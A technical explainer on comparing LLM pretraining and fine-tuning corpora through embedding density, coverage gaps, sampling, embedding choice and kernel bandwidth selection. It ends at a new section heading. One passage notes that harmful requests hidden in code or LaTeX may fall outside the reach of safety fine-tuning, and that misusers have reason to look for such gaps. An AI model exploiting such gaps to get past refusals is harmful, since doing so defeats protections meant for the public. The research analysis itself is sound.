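# Comparing Pretraining and Fine-Tuning Data: Density, Forgetting and Generalisation

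## The two training stages and how their data differ

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), given the text so far. Developers usually build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it only to predict the next token in a very large general collection of text, mostly web pages. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it further on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an instruction with a desired response. The second stage is called alignment fine-tuning when its purpose is to change how the model behaves (its helpfulness, its honesty, what it refuses) rather than what it knows.

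Pretraining and fine-tuning data differ in size, subject, layout and wording. Researchers compare them because the differences may help predict what fine-tuning will do to a model before anyone pays for the training run.

### What each stage trains on

In pretraining every token of a document counts. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

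where π_θ is the probability the model gives and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on fewer tokens. As *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sets it out, the model learns to predict each token of the response from the instruction and the response so far. With x for the instruction and y for the response, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

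The instruction appears only behind the bar. The model conditions on it and gets no training in producing it.

*Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes samples of both kinds of data. The two samples below are about regularisation, a family of techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

| A raw document from the pretraining corpus Dolma | An instruction-response pair |
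|---|---|
| Python code that loads plotting libraries and defines a function for showing images. Then a chapter heading and terse study notes, with formulas in LaTeX source. L1 regularisation gets one line, to the effect that the sparsity it induces selects features. | The instruction asks what L1 regularisation does to a model's parameters and how it helps with feature selection. The response explains in full paragraphs that the method penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, that this pushes the unimportant ones to zero, and that the simpler model overfits less. |

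A language model wrote the pair on the right from pretraining text. Older fine-tuning sets can look quite different. In one sample from Tulu v2, a widely used open collection, the prompt lists several tweets with their sentiment and ends with an unlabelled one, and the whole response is the word "positive".

Pretraining corpora are far larger than fine-tuning sets. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every training stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, and web pages supply 76% of the tokens. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model has 2.27 million examples, about one for every 1,700 pretraining documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all post-training data for the Olmo 3 family, including stages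 after SFT, at 45 billion tokens, so the pretraining corpus is about 130 times as large. For another model, post-trained on a collection called SmolTalk2, it reports 8 trillion pretraining tokens and 37.5 billion post-training tokens, a ratio of about 210 to one. Fine-tuning sets can also be much smaller. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, cite LIMA, which reported strong alignment from roughly a thousand examples.

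Counts of examples flatter the variety of a fine-tuning set. About 753,000 of the Olmo 3 examples are mathematics problems from one source, which repeats its prompts sixteen times with different solutions. That leaves something like 47,000 distinct problems. The set is also lopsided by subject. Mathematics and science make up 42% of the examples and coding 30%, while in the pretraining mix code accounts for 6.9% of tokens and mathematical web pages for 2.6%. (Shares of examples and shares of tokens are only loosely comparable, but this difference is large.)

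Pretraining and fine-tuning data can overlap. After the main pretraining stage, Ettinger and colleagues run a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which already includes 1.1 billion tokens of Tulu 3 fine-tuning data and 5 billion from Flan, an older instruction collection. Anyone comparing the two corpora therefore has to say whether midtraining counts as pretraining or fine-tuning. The team also scored web pages with a quality classifier that used chat and question-answering datasets as examples of good text, then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. The pretraining corpus therefore presumably leans towards the style of fine-tuning data even before any instructions are added, and comparing fine-tuning data with unfiltered web text would show a larger difference.

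### Density, gaps and what they might predict

Here p(x) is the distribution of texts in the pretraining corpus, and q(x) is the distribution in the fine-tuning data. We cannot estimate either one by counting texts, because almost any text longer than a few sentences occurs once or not at all. The usual solution is an embedding, which represents each text as a vector and places similar texts close together. Each corpus becomes a cloud of points, and we can estimate how dense the cloud is in any region.

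Density is how much of a corpus lies near a given point in the embedding space, per unit of volume. Analysts often measure it with a kernel density estimate, which averages smooth bumps, one centred on each data point. From here on, p(x) and q(x) mean the densities at text x's position in that space, so they depend on the embedding as well as the corpora.

The density ratio p(x)/q(x) compares the pretraining density p with the fine-tuning density q at a point x. If a small region holds 2% of the pretraining corpus and 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, the ratio there is about 20. Each density is normalised by the size of its own dataset, so the ratio does not depend on how large the datasets are. A ratio of 1 everywhere would mean that both datasets have the same distribution.

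A coverage gap is a region that is dense in the pretraining corpus and sparse in the fine-tuning data. Liang and colleagues use two rules to find the documents in what they call the difference set. One keeps every pretraining document where the fine-tuning density is below a threshold, and the other keeps those where the density ratio exceeds 1. The two rules can select different documents. The low-density rule keeps a document that is an outlier in both datasets, but such a document does not lie in a coverage gap because the pretraining corpus is also sparse around it.

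All of these quantities come from data alone, but the things people want to predict, forgetting and generalisation, are facts about the trained model. Forgetting is the loss of performance, after fine-tuning, on something the model could do before. Generalisation is performance on inputs unlike the fine-tuning examples. Observing either requires training and testing the model, and whether density predicts either one is an empirical question.

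### Four differences that are easy to run together

Fine-tuning data can differ from pretraining data by covering other topics, using another format, giving another response to the same prompt, or having lower probability under the model. A single density map tends to merge these differences, even though they can vary independently.

A text's topic is what it is about, and its format is its layout, style and setting, such as an encyclopedia article, a forum thread or a dialogue. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats and measured how well one label predicts the other. The score was about 0.10, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. Topic and format therefore vary mostly independently, with some expected exceptions such as software documentation, which is mostly about software.

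In the Olmo 3 data, some text was converted to a new format but kept its topic. Ettinger and colleagues had a language model write reading-comprehension questions and answers about Wikipedia passages, which produced 3 billion tokens of the midtraining mix. Conversely, two of the pairs that Liang and colleagues print share a question-and-answer format but differ in topic. One is about which atoms make up carbon dioxide, and the other is about a matrix from graph theory.

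When Wettig and colleagues grouped web pages by their embeddings, without using labels, the groups followed topic (0.46) far more than format (0.13), and using 576 groups instead of 24 hardly changed this. An embedding map of two corpora will therefore mostly show differences in topic. The finding comes from one embedding model and only from web pages, however. An article and a chat transcript may differ in format more than two kinds of web page do, so format might show up more strongly in a comparison with fine-tuning data.

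In fine-tuning data, the response can vary while the prompt and topic stay fixed. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes a method that collects answers to the same instruction from several models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and keeps those to which the base model assigns the highest probability. The candidate answers differ in wording, in the order of steps, and sometimes in correctness. Differences that don't affect correctness may also matter. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model of classification, that training on correct answers can still cause forgetting if the examples also favour a particular style of answer. The proof covers a linear model that outputs a single token, so it establishes a possible mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect is in practice.

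How surprising a text is depends on both the text and the model. The standard measure is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023, which may assign Paris Saint-Germain a higher probability than Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. A fine-tuning example with the answer "Inter Miami" would be surprising to that model but not to one trained on later text, even though its topic, format and response are the same in both cases.

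Text in a coverage gap is therefore nearly the opposite of surprising text. It is by definition plentiful in pretraining, so the base model should usually predict it well. The text it predicts poorly is more often fine-tuning data that pretraining did not prepare it for.

An average such as perplexity also doesn't show whether the model was unsure or confidently wrong, and the difference may matter. If the correct next token has probability 0.01, the loss on that token is the same whether the model spread its probability thinly over a hundred options or put 0.95 on a wrong one. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the second case a confident conflict, and reports that ordinary SFT data contain a sizeable cluster of such tokens while text generated by the model itself does not. In a pilot experiment, ignoring tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy (how spread out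 the model's guesses are) during training nearly removed forgetting on the benchmarks tested.

### A shift in inputs and a shift in responses

Any distribution over instruction-response pairs can be written as q(x, y) = q(x) · q(y | x), where q(x) is the distribution of inputs and q(y | x) is the distribution of responses to a given input. A pretraining document isn't divided this way, but we can split it at any point and treat the text before the split as x and the text after it as y. Then p(y | x) describes how the pretraining corpus tends to continue x. The pretraining and fine-tuning corpora can differ in either factor.

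In an input shift, p(x) and q(x) differ while p(y | x) = q(y | x). Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes it as the most commonly considered kind of shift and the easiest to handle without further training. If fine-tuning data consisted only of textbook proofs, continued as textbooks continue them, only the inputs would have shifted. In a response shift, p(y | x) and q(y | x) differ. The technical term is concept shift, but *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) warns that some authors use that term for any distribution shift, which is a reason to prefer "response shift".

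In a pure response shift, the input stays the same and only the response changes. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe. A base model may treat the request as part of a pattern, like a list on a web page, and continue with a request for a cake recipe. Instruction tuning teaches it to supply the tiramisu recipe. Much of alignment fine-tuning is similar, since it aims to change what follows a given request.

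The two shifts call for different remedies. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that one can treat an input shift by reweighting. If ℓ(x) is the loss on input x, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\right],$$

so examples drawn from q can stand in for p, provided each one counts in proportion to the density ratio. The formula also shows where this breaks down. In a coverage gap q(x) is close to zero, a handful of examples carry enormous weights, and where q(x) is exactly zero there is nothing to weight. Only new data can fill the hole. Against a response shift the weights are useless, because an example teaches the new response however much or little it counts.

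A density map of the prompts also misses differences in the responses. If two fine-tuning sets have identical prompts, but one has helpful answers and the other has refusals, their maps will be identical even though the sets would produce very different models. Liang and colleagues embed each instruction together with its response, which captures some of the difference in responses but combines it with any difference in instructions in a single number.

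Evidence on forgetting is the main reason to keep them separate. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the fine-tuned model's outputs have moved from the base model's on the new task. They measured this on the fine-tuning inputs using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the result does not capture differences in p(x). Similarly, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT causes substantially less forgetting when the model being trained generates new responses at the start of each pass through the data, although responses from the initial model alone are not enough. If these results hold broadly, a map of inputs may miss most of what drives forgetting.

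The model's inputs also shift between training and use. During training, the model predicts each token of a response from the correct tokens before it, but in use it has only its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Shen and colleagues class this as covariate shift and argue that the errors compound as the response gets longer. Comparing the two datasets cannot detect this shift, because the model produces these inputs only when it is running.

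### What the comparison is for

People compare p with q to try to predict what the fine-tuned model will forget, what it will generalise, and where its alignment training will have no effect.

The obvious guess is that the model first forgets skills in the coverage gaps, since fine-tuning has no examples there to maintain them. The work on response shift suggests that forgetting may instead depend on how strongly the new responses shift the model away from its old ones, regardless of which prompts fine-tuning covers.

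*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that fine-tuning on responses alone, with no instructions, still yields a model that follows instructions. New behaviour can evidently generalise far from the inputs used in training, at least when the base model is already close to having it, so its reliability does not always fall with distance from the dense regions of q.

The reach of alignment training also depends partly on generalisation, but its failures are harder to notice than a lost skill, which lowers a benchmark score. If refusals do not extend to some region of the data, the gap goes unnoticed until somebody makes a harmful request there. About 90,000 examples in the Olmo 3 set, or 4%, come from safety datasets. If most of these are plain conversational requests, a dangerous request buried in source code or in the LaTeX of a physics paper may fall in a region where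 the pretraining data are dense but there are no safety examples.

How much such a gap matters depends on the queries people send to the deployed model, a distribution that Shen and colleagues write as P_use and that is separate from both corpora. For everyday helpfulness, a gap does little harm if users' queries never fall in it. For refusals, it is unsafe to assume that users will miss the gap, because anyone trying to misuse the model has a reason to look for it.

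## Sampling, splitting and embedding the two corpora

Estimating density requires converting both corpora into sets of vectors. This involves five choices: which corpora to compare, how to sample them, how much text each vector represents, which part of a fine-tuning example to embed, and which embedding model to use. Any of these choices can change the result, so a published comparison that leaves one unstated is hard to interpret.

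### Models with both corpora public

The comparison needs the text that developers actually trained a model on, and few of them publish it. Most "open" models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model but not its training data. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, a study of how training-data density relates to model performance, already called full access to the data of new models increasingly rare. Both corpora, or a reasonable substitute for one of them, are available for these families:

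| Model family | Pretraining corpus | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The Pile, also in a deduplicated version | None released; Tulu v2 can stand in |
| OLMo (first generation) | Dolma | Tulu v2 |
| MAP-Neo | Matrix | Neo-SFT |
| Olmo 3 | Dolma 3 Mix | Dolci Think SFT, Dolci Instruct SFT |

Liang and colleagues used the first three pairs. Ettinger and colleagues also count Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open. On 3 September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters. The release includes training data and intermediate checkpoints, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Anyone using it would first need to check that "training data" covers the fine-tuning examples as well as the pretraining text. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, announced a further week of fully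 open releases on 30 November 2026, covering model training among other subjects, so a successor to Dolma 3 may well appear there.

Olmo 3 is probably the best default for a new comparison because its developers published the data for every stage. They also offer a sample mix of 150 billion pretraining tokens, about 2.5% of the whole, for people with less computing power. The release contains both "pools" (9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for pretraining) and "mixes" (the tokens the model trained on). The mix repeats some pages several times and leaves others out, so a sample from the pool would misrepresent the training data.

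Midtraining data are best embedded as a third corpus. They make up under 2% of the text used before fine-tuning, so a sample pooled with the pretraining data would contain very little midtraining text. The model is also trained on them late, when they may well affect its behaviour more than their small share suggests.

### When the pretraining corpus is secret

Liang and colleagues say their method also works for closed models, but they tested it only on the three open families. There are a few ways to proceed without the real corpus, but all are weaker than using it.

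An open corpus can stand in for a secret pretraining corpus. Large pretraining corpora draw heavily on the same public web, so a gap between Dolma 3 and a fine-tuning set probably also exists between a secret web corpus and that set. This inference is much less reliable for licensed books, private code and synthetic text. It is safer to repeat the analysis with a second open corpus, such as the Pile, and trust only the gaps that appear with both.

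If the base model's weights are public, one can also sample from the model. Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce the distribution of its corpus, so text generated from an empty prompt, without adjusting the model's probabilities, is roughly a sample from p. The text includes the model's own mistakes and presumably leans towards the data the model was trained on last. Ettinger and colleagues note, however, that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no released base version.

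Computing the base model's perplexity on the fine-tuning examples takes even less compute, but it can't reveal a coverage gap, because those examples don't include the text in the gap. Finding a gap requires candidate texts from elsewhere, which again means using a stand-in corpus.

### Drawing the sample

A fine-tuning set is usually small enough to embed whole. A pretraining corpus isn't, and taking its first hundred thousand documents would be a mistake, since large corpora often come in files grouped by source. Liang and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which reads the corpus once, never holds more than k items in memory, and does not need to know how many items there are. It works as follows:

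1. Keep the first k items. They fill k numbered slots.
2. For each later item, number i in the stream, draw a random whole number j from 1 to i.
3. If j is at most k, put item i in slot j and throw out what was there. Otherwise discard item i.

Item i therefore enters with probability k/i, and each item already in the reservoir is replaced with probability 1/i. In a stream of four items, A to D, with k = 2, A and B enter automatically. C enters with probability 2/3, and A and B each have a 1/3 chance of being replaced. D enters with probability 2/4, and each item then in the reservoir has a 1/4 chance of being replaced.

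| Item | Enters | Survives C's arrival | Survives D's arrival | Ends in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| C | 2/3 | – | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| D | 1/2 | – | – | 1/2 |

The same cancellation happens in a stream of any length n. For an item that arrives after the reservoir is full,

$$\frac{k}{i}\cdot\frac{i}{i+1}\cdot\frac{i+1}{i+2}\cdots\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{k}{n},$$

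and for the first k items the product starts at k/(k+1) and comes to the same value.

The sample size limits how small a region one can study. A sample of k items includes about ks items from a region with a share s of the corpus, give or take √(ks). With k = 100,000, a region holding 0.1% of the corpus yields about 100 items, and the estimate of its share has a relative error of roughly 10%. With k = 10,000, the region yields about 10 items, and the error is about a third.

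Uniform sampling also requires choosing a unit to sample. Sampling whole documents gives a three-line forum post the same weight as a textbook, although the textbook had far more influence on the model because the model trained on every token. Splitting documents into passages first and sampling the passages corrects this, because each document is then represented in proportion to its length.

The analyst must also decide whether to keep repeated examples in the fine-tuning data. The repeated mathematics problems in the Olmo 3 set, for instance, form a dense spot in any map. They should stay if the aim is to describe what the model trained on, but it is better to keep one copy of each if the aim is to find out which problems the set covers.

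### Splitting documents into passages

Each point in the embedding space represents a segment of text, whose length the researcher chooses. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use two extremes to show why this choice matters. Treating the whole corpus as one segment would give a single point and no meaningful density, while treating every token as its own segment would reduce the density to a table of word frequencies.

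Realistic choices differ less, but still enough to matter. Imagine a physics paper of 10,000 words that includes 500 words of data-analysis code. If the paper is embedded whole, it becomes one point among the physics papers, and the code hardly affects where that point lies. If it is split into 50-word passages that start every 40 words, it becomes about 250 points. About a dozen of these lie among program code, and others lie near reference lists and acknowledgements. The same pretraining corpus could therefore look sparse in a region of a map of whole documents but dense in that region of a map of passages.

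Kirchenbauer and colleagues used this passage length and spacing on the deduplicated Pile, splitting its 134 million documents into about 3.5 billion passages, or some 26 per document. The passages overlap by ten words so that a search is less likely to miss a match that straddles a boundary. The team chose short passages because the texts they wanted to compare with the corpus were short, and because a small embedding model can represent a few sentences more faithfully than a long document. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary and lacked the resources to test others. Short passages can also lose context. For example, "it rose by a further 5% the following year" has no recognisable subject once it is separated from its paragraph.

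Leaving documents whole does not avoid the problem, because embedding models have a length limit, often around 512 tokens, and drop whatever exceeds it. The physics paper above is roughly 13,000 tokens long, so a model with that limit would embed only about 4% of it: the title, the abstract and the start of the introduction. For a source-code file, the embedded part may be the licence notice and the import statements. The density map is then based on the beginnings of documents rather than their full content. Truncation distorts the pretraining data more, because many fine-tuning examples fit within the limit, although those with long reasoning traces do not.

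Some embedding models accept longer inputs. The limit for bge-m3, one of the two models that Liang and colleagues tried, is 8,192 tokens. But the collection of scientific PDFs in the Olmo 3 data has 22.3 million documents above roughly that length. A single vector for 8,000 tokens also has to blend everything the document discusses.

Packing causes another kind of blending. Developers often join short training documents end to end to fill a fixed length, and some researchers embed these packed sequences as they are. If a sequence contains the end of a recipe and the start of a court ruling, its vector probably lies between those of the two texts, in a region where neither belongs.

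Splitting the pretraining documents into passages about as long as a typical fine-tuning example seems safest, because a difference in length alone can separate the two corpora in the embedding space. Both corpora also have to be processed the same way. Kirchenbauer and colleagues stress that a text present in both datasets should get the same vector each time, which fails if one copy has been split differently or wrapped in a template. Role labels and standard system prompts therefore have to be removed from the fine-tuning examples before embedding.

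### Which part of an example to embed

One can embed the instruction of a fine-tuning example, the response, or both.

Embedding the instruction gives an estimate of the input distribution, q(x). This helps show whether fine-tuning covers the requests that users will make. It is less suitable for comparison with pretraining data, because web pages are mostly statements and instructions are mostly requests. For that reason alone, the embedding of a question about photosynthesis may be some distance from that of an encyclopedia article on the subject. Embedding models built for question answering reduce this distance because they are trained to place a question near the passages that answer it.

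Embedding the response represents the text that the model learns to produce. Responses resemble documents more than instructions do, so the comparison with pretraining data is fairer. This method works badly when the response has no subject matter of its own, such as the one-word answer "positive" in a Tulu v2 sentiment example. A map of responses alone would be nearly useless for safety data, because a thousand short refusals form one tight cluster even if the requests behind them range from chemistry to fraud.

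The drawback of embedding the instruction and response together, as Liang and colleagues do, is that their relative weights vary between examples. Many embedding models average over tokens, so an instruction of 20 tokens with a response of 400 makes up about 5% of the average, while the instruction in the sentiment example makes up nearly all of it. The distance between two joined examples can therefore reflect mainly their responses in one case and mainly their instructions in another.

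Embedding a fine-tuning set three times takes little compute compared with embedding the pretraining sample, so there is no strong reason to pick only one field. The joined text is a reasonable basis for the main map. If a gap appears in the joined text but not in the instructions, it probably comes from how the responses are written.

### Choosing the embedding model

The embedding model determines which texts count as similar, so it deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Most comparisons use an off-the-shelf, general-purpose model, often one trained for search. The main alternative is to use hidden states, the vectors a language model computes internally as it processes a text. A model's own hidden states are an attractive choice for predicting what that model will do, since they reflect how it represents the text.

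*Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It compares five ways of embedding text from the Pile. Three use off-the-shelf models: the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), BERT, and Gecko, a newer model designed for search. The other two use a 200-million-parameter language model trained for the study on 200 billion tokens of the Pile. One averages the model's final hidden states over the text. The other averages its input vectors, one fixed vector per token, which ignores word order and takes almost no compute.

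In their first test they asked whether texts that lie close together are also about equally hard for a language model. They grouped the texts into clusters of similar size and recorded the loss on each text of a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, partway through its training. Their score is

$$V=\frac{\text{variance of the loss over all texts}}{\text{average variance of the loss within a cluster}}.$$

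Random clusters give V = 1. At one checkpoint the overall variance was 0.521, so V = 2 would mean a variance of about 0.26 within clusters. Both embeddings from the small language model scored clearly higher than those from the three off-the-shelf models, at every checkpoint and cluster size. Gecko generally did no better than the much older BERT and USE, so progress in search had not led to higher scores on this measure.

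They also measured how often a cluster's texts came from a single source, such as Wikipedia or a code archive. Most of the embeddings did fairly well, and the small language model again did best. Gecko came third despite its poor result on loss. An embedding can evidently group texts by source without grouping them by difficulty, so well-separated clusters don't prove that an embedding will predict model behaviour.

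In the last test, they used each embedding to choose training data. They grouped the texts into about 170 million clusters, kept the most central text from each, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the selected texts, which made up a fifth of the Pile. The table gives average scores over 23 benchmark tasks and three training runs. The right-hand column is calculated from the published scores and leaves out Lambada, a task in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

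| Embedding used to select the data | All 23 tasks | Without Lambada |
|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 51.9 | 53.3 |
| USE | 52.9 | 53.9 |
| BERT | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Gecko | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| Small language model, input vectors | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Small language model, hidden states | 53.8 | 54.7 |

Gecko's second place depends on Lambada, where it scored almost 19 points above random selection. On the other 22 tasks, the three off-the-shelf models are level, and the hidden states still lead them by about 0.8 points. This advantage is modest but consistent with the result on loss.

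The small model had an advantage in the loss test because it shared its training data and objective with the model whose losses it was grouping. This is mostly a reason to use such a model for a density comparison, which also aims to predict how a particular model behaves. A more serious limitation is that all the texts were pretraining data, so Sam and colleagues did not test whether hidden states are better at placing a chat transcript in relation to a web page.

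Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried hidden states and saw no clear gain. They compared density estimates from the final layer of their fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with those from a small search model. The two findings are compatible. Their preliminary trial mainly tested whether embeddings could recognise copies and paraphrases of test questions, which almost any competent embedding can do. Predicting the loss on unrelated texts is harder and leaves more room for one embedding to beat another. The fine-tuning data had also already altered the hidden states they used, so the base model is a more neutral choice for comparing the two corpora.

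Larger general-purpose embedding models may be worth using when fine distinctions matter. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) embedded posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health, with two sizes of the Qwen3 embedding model. The distances between communities partly matched how much the conditions' symptoms overlap, more so with the 4-billion-parameter model than with the 0.6-billion one. Much of this agreement remained after controlling for emotional tone, writing style and topic. They warn that communities can separate cleanly because of jargon and style, so good separation alone doesn't show that the distances are meaningful.

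It is unclear how much the choice of embedding model affects downstream performance. Liang and colleagues found gaps using either bge-m3 or all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and fast model, and filled them with new training examples. Depending on the rule for finding gaps, the average benchmark gain was 3.8 or 4.3 points with bge-m3 and 3.0 or 3.1 with MiniLM. Each setting has only one reported score, so a difference of about a point could be noise.

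The choice of model often depends on the available compute. Most groups cannot run a model with billions of parameters over 3.5 billion passages, but they can run one over a sample of 100,000. A small model trained on the same corpus takes the least compute to produce hidden states that fit the data. The Pythia family includes several such models, but the smallest Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters. For Olmo 3, a practical plan is to make the main map with a general-purpose model and repeat it on a smaller sample with the base model's hidden states.

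Any embedding model is worth testing on texts whose similarity is known. Kirchenbauer and colleagues planted an exact copy and three paraphrases of each of 1,000 test questions in a fine-tuning set of about 100,000 examples, then searched for each question's ten nearest neighbours. The search recovered over 92% of the planted texts. A model that fails such a test on a sample of the actual data will not give a usable density estimate.

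## Estimating and comparing density

Once both corpora are represented as vectors, we can estimate the density of each around a point and divide one estimate by the other. The division is error-prone where the fine-tuning data are sparse, because their estimated density there is close to zero and a tiny absolute error can change the ratio a thousandfold.

### The kernel density estimate

With a Gaussian bump on each data point, the kernel density estimate (KDE) at a point x from n vectors x₁ to x_n in d dimensions is

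$$\hat p_h(x)=\frac{1}{n\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,h^{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where ‖x − x_i‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and h is the bandwidth. A data point exactly at x contributes the full height of its bump. One at distance h contributes 61% as much, one at 2h contributes 14%, and one at 4h contributes 0.03%.

The factor (2π)^{d/2}h^d is the normalising constant, which makes the estimate integrate to 1. Many implementations drop it. *DEANN* (Karppa, Aumüller and Pagh, 2021) defines the KDE without it, so the values lie between 0 and 1 and are an average similarity between x and the data. Dropping the constant doesn't change how points rank, and it cancels in a density ratio if both corpora have the same bandwidth. If the bandwidths differ, omitting it can distort the ratio greatly, because h is raised to the power d. In 384 dimensions,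 a common size for small embedding models, the constants for bandwidths of 0.5 and 0.4 differ by a factor of about 10³⁷.

Normalised densities in so many dimensions are also hard to interpret on their own. With h = 0.5 and 384 dimensions, no point can have a density above about 2 × 10⁻³⁸. The Python library scikit-learn returns the logarithm of the density, which, according to its documentation, will be low for high-dimensional data. Only differences between points, or between corpora at the same point, are informative, so a low value alone does not indicate a gap.

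### How the bandwidth changes the ratio

The estimated density ratio is p̂(x)/q̂(x), where p̂ is estimated from the pretraining sample and q̂ from the fine-tuning data. Its natural logarithm, log p̂(x) − log q̂(x), is usually more convenient because it is 0 where the two densities are equal, and swapping them changes only its sign. For example, ratios of 20 and 1/20 become +3.0 and −3.0.

Suppose the embedding space is a single line, with pretraining texts at 0, 0, 1 and 5 and fine-tuning texts at 4, 5, 5 and 6. At x = 0 with bandwidth 1, the pretraining bumps add up to

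$$1+1+e^{-1/2}+e^{-25/2}\approx 2.607,$$

and the fine-tuning bumps to

$$e^{-16/2}+2e^{-25/2}+e^{-36/2}\approx 0.000343.$$

Both sets have four points and the same bandwidth, so everything except the sums cancels and the ratio is about 7,600. With bandwidth 3, the sums are 3.195 and 1.045, so the ratio is about 3.1.

On the same data, both bandwidths give a higher density for pretraining text than for fine-tuning text at 0, but ratios of 7,600 and 3 would lead to very different decisions about what to add to a fine-tuning set. The larger ratio mostly reflects the shape of the kernel, because the nearest fine-tuning text is four bandwidths away, where a Gaussian is close to zero. An exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x_i|/h), falls off more slowly and gives a ratio of about 69 with the same bandwidth of 1. Because the exact size of a very large ratio depends so much on the kernel, the ratio is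 best read only as a sign that no fine-tuning text lies within a few bandwidths.

A point's own bump also distorts the density estimate at that point. At x = 5 with bandwidth 1, the ratio is 0.31, so the pretraining corpus looks about a third as dense as the fine-tuning data. Nearly all of that pretraining density comes from the single text at 5. Leaving that text out and averaging over the other three lowers the ratio to about 0.00014. Liang and colleagues' density-ratio rule avoids this distortion by omitting a pretraining document from the sum when estimating the pretraining density at that document, which matters most for isolated documents.

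### Choosing the bandwidth by held-out likelihood

The bandwidth can't be chosen by asking which one gives the data the highest density. As *Kernel Estimator and Bandwidth Selection for Density and its Derivatives* (2020) points out, that criterion always picks h = 0, which puts an infinitely narrow spike on each data point. The usual solution is to score the estimate on texts that did not contribute to it. One can set some texts aside, or leave out one text at a time and average the results:

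$$\mathrm{CV}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \hat p_{h,-i}(x_i),$$

where p̂_{h,−i} is the estimate from all the data except x_i. The best bandwidth is the one with the highest score. Too narrow a bandwidth gives the omitted texts almost no density, and too wide a bandwidth spreads the density over empty space. The score also has a clean interpretation. For new texts drawn from p, the expected log density equals a constant minus the KL divergence from p to the estimate, so maximising it brings the estimate as close to p as that measure allows.

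For the example on the line, the scores are:

| Bandwidth | Ratio at x = 0 | Score, pretraining texts | Score, fine-tuning texts | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,600 | −3.73 | −1.47 | −2.60 |
| 2 | 12.5 | −2.60 | −1.77 | −2.18 |
| 3 | 3.1 | −2.54 | −2.09 | −2.31 |

The best bandwidth differs between the two corpora. The fine-tuning texts sit close together, so a narrow bump works well for them. The pretraining texts include an outlier at 5, and a bandwidth of 1 gives it almost no density when its own bump is left out. Something similar probably happens with real data, since fine-tuning sets tend to be more concentrated than the web. Using a separate bandwidth for each corpus would mix differences in smoothing into the ratio. It seems better to use one bandwidth for both and choose the one with the best average of the two scores, which is 2 here. Pooling all the texts would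 make the choice depend mostly on the larger corpus. Four texts per corpus are far too few to trust the answer.

Duplicates undermine this procedure. If a text has an exact copy, leaving out one still leaves the other at distance zero, which lowers the chosen bandwidth. If every text had a copy, the score would again be best at h = 0. *A flexible method for estimating luminosity functions via Kernel Density Estimation* (2022) solves this problem in astronomical data with repeated values by leaving out every matching observation. The same fix suits the repeated mathematics prompts in the Olmo 3 set.

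Even without duplicates, the method is biased. *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics* (2012) warns that cross-validated bandwidths vary a lot from sample to sample and are usually too narrow. In a search for coverage gaps, too narrow a bandwidth is worse than too wide a one because it creates spurious gaps between fine-tuning examples.

The right bandwidth also depends on the question. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose theirs partly by checking how well the density separated test questions with planted paraphrases from other questions, and narrow bandwidths worked best. They then used 0.1 to detect such near copies and 0.5 to measure broader similarity in the pretraining corpus. Held-out likelihood would have given a single bandwidth for both uses. For comparing corpora, I expect it is enough to try the bandwidth that maximises held-out likelihood and one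 on either side of it. If a region changes from gap to non-gap within that range, the data don't settle whether it is a gap.

### Why distances lose contrast

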